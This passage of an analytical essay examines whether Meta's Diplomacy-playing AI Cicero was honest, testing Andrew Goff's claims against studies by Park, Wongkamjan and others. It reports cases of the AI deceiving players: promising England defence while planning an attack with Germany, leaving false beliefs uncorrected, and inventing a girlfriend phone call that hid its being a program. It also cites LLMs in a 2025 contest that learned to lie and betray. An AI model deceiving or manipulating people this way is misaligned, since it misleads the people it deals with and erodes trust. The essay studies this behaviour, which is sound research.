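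This process doesn't make Cicero tell England that the plan has changed, and the filter for strategic value may remove a warning if Cicero writes one. If a person changes plans and keeps quiet because the other player's trust is useful, they are deceiving that player, even if the promise was sincere. Goff himself usually tells people when he is attacking them.

Goff's claim that Cicero was honest is weaker for promises about later turns. Cicero's planner chose moves only for the current turn, and the later moves in its intent came from a model that predicted what humans would do. If Cicero promised peace for the following year, it had no strategic plan for that year that the promise could reflect.

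Cicero also sent some messages that contradicted its plan from the start. About 2% of an early version's annotated messages did so, and the team's check missed roughly a third of these. If the final version erred at the same rate, about 50 of its 5,277 league messages would have contradicted its plan when it sent them. This estimate is rough, and the final version may well have been better. Goff could fairly call such messages accidents, because the language model had failed to follow the plan, but Cicero still hadn't "meant" them in his sense.

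### Park and colleagues' examples

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined the transcripts of Cicero's games and concluded that it was "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth, and they don't require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. Goff's defense is about the planner's intent, so even if he is right about that, Cicero could still be deceptive by this definition.

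Park and colleagues' main example is from Game 438141, in which Cicero played France and finished with more than twice as many centers as the runner-up. Cicero first planned with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England there if anyone invaded. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany to go ahead and added that England thought it had French support. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it had planned the attack before it promised England anything.

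One change of plan can't explain this, but Cicero may have planned to attack, switched to helping England and then switched back. Alternatively, the machines writing to England and Germany could have been following different plans. To keep up with the five-minute turns in blitz games, the team used a separate machine for the conversation with each player and another to update the orders. A new message interrupted only the machine handling its sender's conversation, so the other conversations could lag slightly behind.

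This is probably the best reply Goff could make. It would clear Cicero of plotting against England but also weaken Goff's claim that Cicero meant what it sent, because Cicero may have had no single plan at the time.

Cicero's last message to Germany is harder to defend, because it described England's mistaken belief, which Cicero then left uncorrected. If a human player did this, most people would say they were deceiving England from then on, even if the original promise had been sincere. The transcript doesn't show what Cicero was planning when it sent each message, but a log of its intents could show whether the promise was false from the start or Cicero dropped it later.

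Two of the other examples look like dropped promises. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone but quickly proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take easy gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. The language model may well have made up that explanation, since an intent contains moves but no reasons for them.

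Cicero's clearest falsehood came after it went offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Replanning can't explain this message, which had nothing to do with moves. Goff's best reply is that the language model was imitating human small talk and that nobody had designed it to win trust this way. Bakhtin and colleagues knew that the model invented details about its personal life, and they blocked roughly 100 words and phrases to make this and similar mistakes rarer, but this message evidently got through.

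Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. A truthful answer would have revealed that it was a program, which the team was hiding from the players. Zijlstra gives a similar example in which Cicero claimed not to have seen a message in time, and players often kept cooperating.

These examples show that "only ever by accident" is too generous a description of how Cicero affected other players. Park and colleagues selected the examples and didn't report a rate, so we can't tell from them how common such behavior was.

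### How often Cicero broke its word

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues measured this in 24 new games totaling over 200 hours of human playing time. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. The players knew that a program was taking part. They labeled the messages they sent as true, false or neutral, and marked any they received that seemed to be lies.

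Human players suspected Cicero of lying about twice as often as they suspected each other. They marked 1,005 of the 6,960 messages they received from Cicero as lies (14.4%), compared with 162 of 2,276 from other people (7.1%). But they were very poor at detecting lies. People admitted to 45 lies in their messages to other humans, and the recipients caught only five of them. The senders hadn't marked the other 157 suspected messages as lies. Players also became good at identifying Cicero during a game, so they may have suspected its messages because they distrusted the program.

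Wongkamjan and colleagues also used software to compare the moves players promised with the orders they gave. By this measure, Cicero broke its word to people in 0.76% of its messages, while people broke their word to each other in 1.5%. That seems to support Goff's "just rarely". However, Cicero wrote about twice as many messages per seat as the humans did, which makes its rate per message look lower. The last three rows below are calculated from the study's totals, including messages between copies of Cicero:

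| | Cicero | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Seats across the 24 games | 99 | 69 |
| Messages sent | 20,270 | 7,395 |
| Broken commitments detected | 130 | 98 |
| Messages per seat | 205 | 107 |
| Broken commitments per 100 messages | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Broken commitments per seat | 1.3 | 1.4 |

In a typical game, then, Cicero broke its word about as often as a human player. A rate per promise would be a better measure than either of these, but the study doesn't give one.

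The software was also unreliable. Only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it missed nearly 30% of the real ones. It looked for specific moves, so it couldn't detect a player who agreed to an alliance and then betrayed it. It also counted an honest change of plan as a broken commitment if the player didn't mention the change, so the figures don't distinguish promises that were false when made from promises dropped later. They are still better evidence than a few striking transcripts, and they don't suggest that Cicero was unusually treacherous or faithful.

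### Whether honesty helped Cicero win

Goff's claim that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie is harder to assess, because Bakhtin and colleagues report no test of an honest version against a less honest one. The closest test compared the full Cicero with a version that had no intents. Against six copies of the full Cicero, that version averaged 14.5% of the points, about the same as the 14.3% the full version would get. It also did slightly better than the full version against programs that imitated humans. These results don't refute Goff's claim either, because the version without intents also had its filters turned off, and the team considered simulated games an unreliable way to judge dialogue.

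The team never tried that version against people. Goff may have seen unpublished results or formed an impression during development, but he didn't give Vice any figures.

The games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran suggest that Cicero didn't need much trust to win. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and won 20 of the 24 games, compared with the 14 or so they would have won if all players had been equally good. People followed only 10.9% of Cicero's attempts to persuade them to change their moves, compared with 21.1% of other people's attempts. They also lied to Cicero more, in about 5% of their messages to it and 2% of those to each other. If honesty had been winning Cicero loyal allies, the opposite results would be more likely. People may have distrusted Cicero partly because they knew they were playing a program, which people in the 2022 league didn't know.

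Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which every player was a copy of Cicero. In each game, only three of the seven copies could send messages. Depending on the game, those three wrote freely, sent only messages about moves, or sent random messages from old games. They did best when limited to messages about moves, but this gained them only 0.2 supply centers over random messages, and the true effect could easily have been zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centers.

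So Cicero could do without most of its conversation when playing against itself, but this is a poor test of Goff's argument because he thinks honesty works by winning the trust of people who remember being lied to. Cicero doesn't consider how its messages will affect a relationship later in the game. The experiment does show that Cicero was strong for reasons unrelated to honesty. In a comment on a post by the blogger Zvi, a co-author of the *Science* paper similarly reported that expert players thought Cicero's strategy and tactics were extremely strong but that its dialogue could be better.

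Goff also told Vice that the best human players learn that lying is a poor strategy and that "Cicero learnt that too". Adam Lerer, another of the lead researchers, said instead that the team mostly made Cicero not lie. The *Science* paper supports Lerer's account. The researchers chose to base Cicero's messages on the move it planned to make, and wrote that this maximized its honesty. They also removed the most deceptive-looking turns from the data for the model that labeled intents. Cicero improved its strategy by playing against itself, but those practice games contained no messages, so it had no opportunity to learn that lying is a poor strategy.

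USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* makes a similar mistake in saying Cicero learned "on its own" to balance deception and honesty. According to Screenshot's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans*, early versions were outright deceptive, and researchers had to add filters to make Cicero lie less. Brown said the researchers were filtering out the most extreme deception, but Cicero would still "strategically leave out information".

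Goff's claim to Vice that the language model had to overcome all the human lying in its training data is better supported. Removing the most deceptive-looking turns raised the accuracy of the intent labels from 93% to 97% on the team's small test set of 194 messages, a difference of about eight messages. The test measured how well the labels matched the messages, not how many games Cicero won.

Goff's claim about announcing attacks is more doubtful. He said that as Cicero became more truthful, it gave away more of its attacks, and that this "didn't matter". He thought Cicero had learned on its own not to volunteer information, though it would usually answer a direct question honestly. But the researchers worried enough about these leaks to build the filter for strategic value, which they set to intervene in roughly 15% of cases. Zijlstra's account of Cicero going silent before an unwelcome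 move also suggests it often didn't announce its attacks. Goff may be right that announcing them would have done little harm, but the team doesn't seem to have relied on that.

A later contest gives some evidence against the broader claim that lying is a poor strategy. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) reported that the most successful models learned to lie to and betray the other players. All the players were language models, so the result doesn't show that the same approach would work against experienced human players.

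### Goff's other remarks about AI

Goff was evidently delighted that an AI seemed to confirm his case for honest play, and called this one of the project's most interesting findings. He also praised the project's handling of privacy, telling Vice that the team's concern for it was "extreme" and that the researchers treated ethics as part of the challenge instead of an obstacle.

The published details support him on privacy. The website webDiplomacy used software to remove personal information from players' messages before giving them to Meta. In a test on 100 games, the software caught everything that people had redacted by hand. Only the paper's authors could use the messages. The same process removed personal details during Cicero's live games.

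Screenshot also reported Goff's observation that Cicero never seeks revenge. He meant it as a strength, and it probably helps Cicero work with former enemies. But a player who never retaliates is also safer to lie to. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggested that people lied to Cicero more often partly because they believed it didn't hold grudges.

There is no record of Goff commenting publicly on AI between 2024 and December 2026, or of his views on AI risk or regulation at any time. His enthusiasm for Cicero isn't evidence of a position on either.
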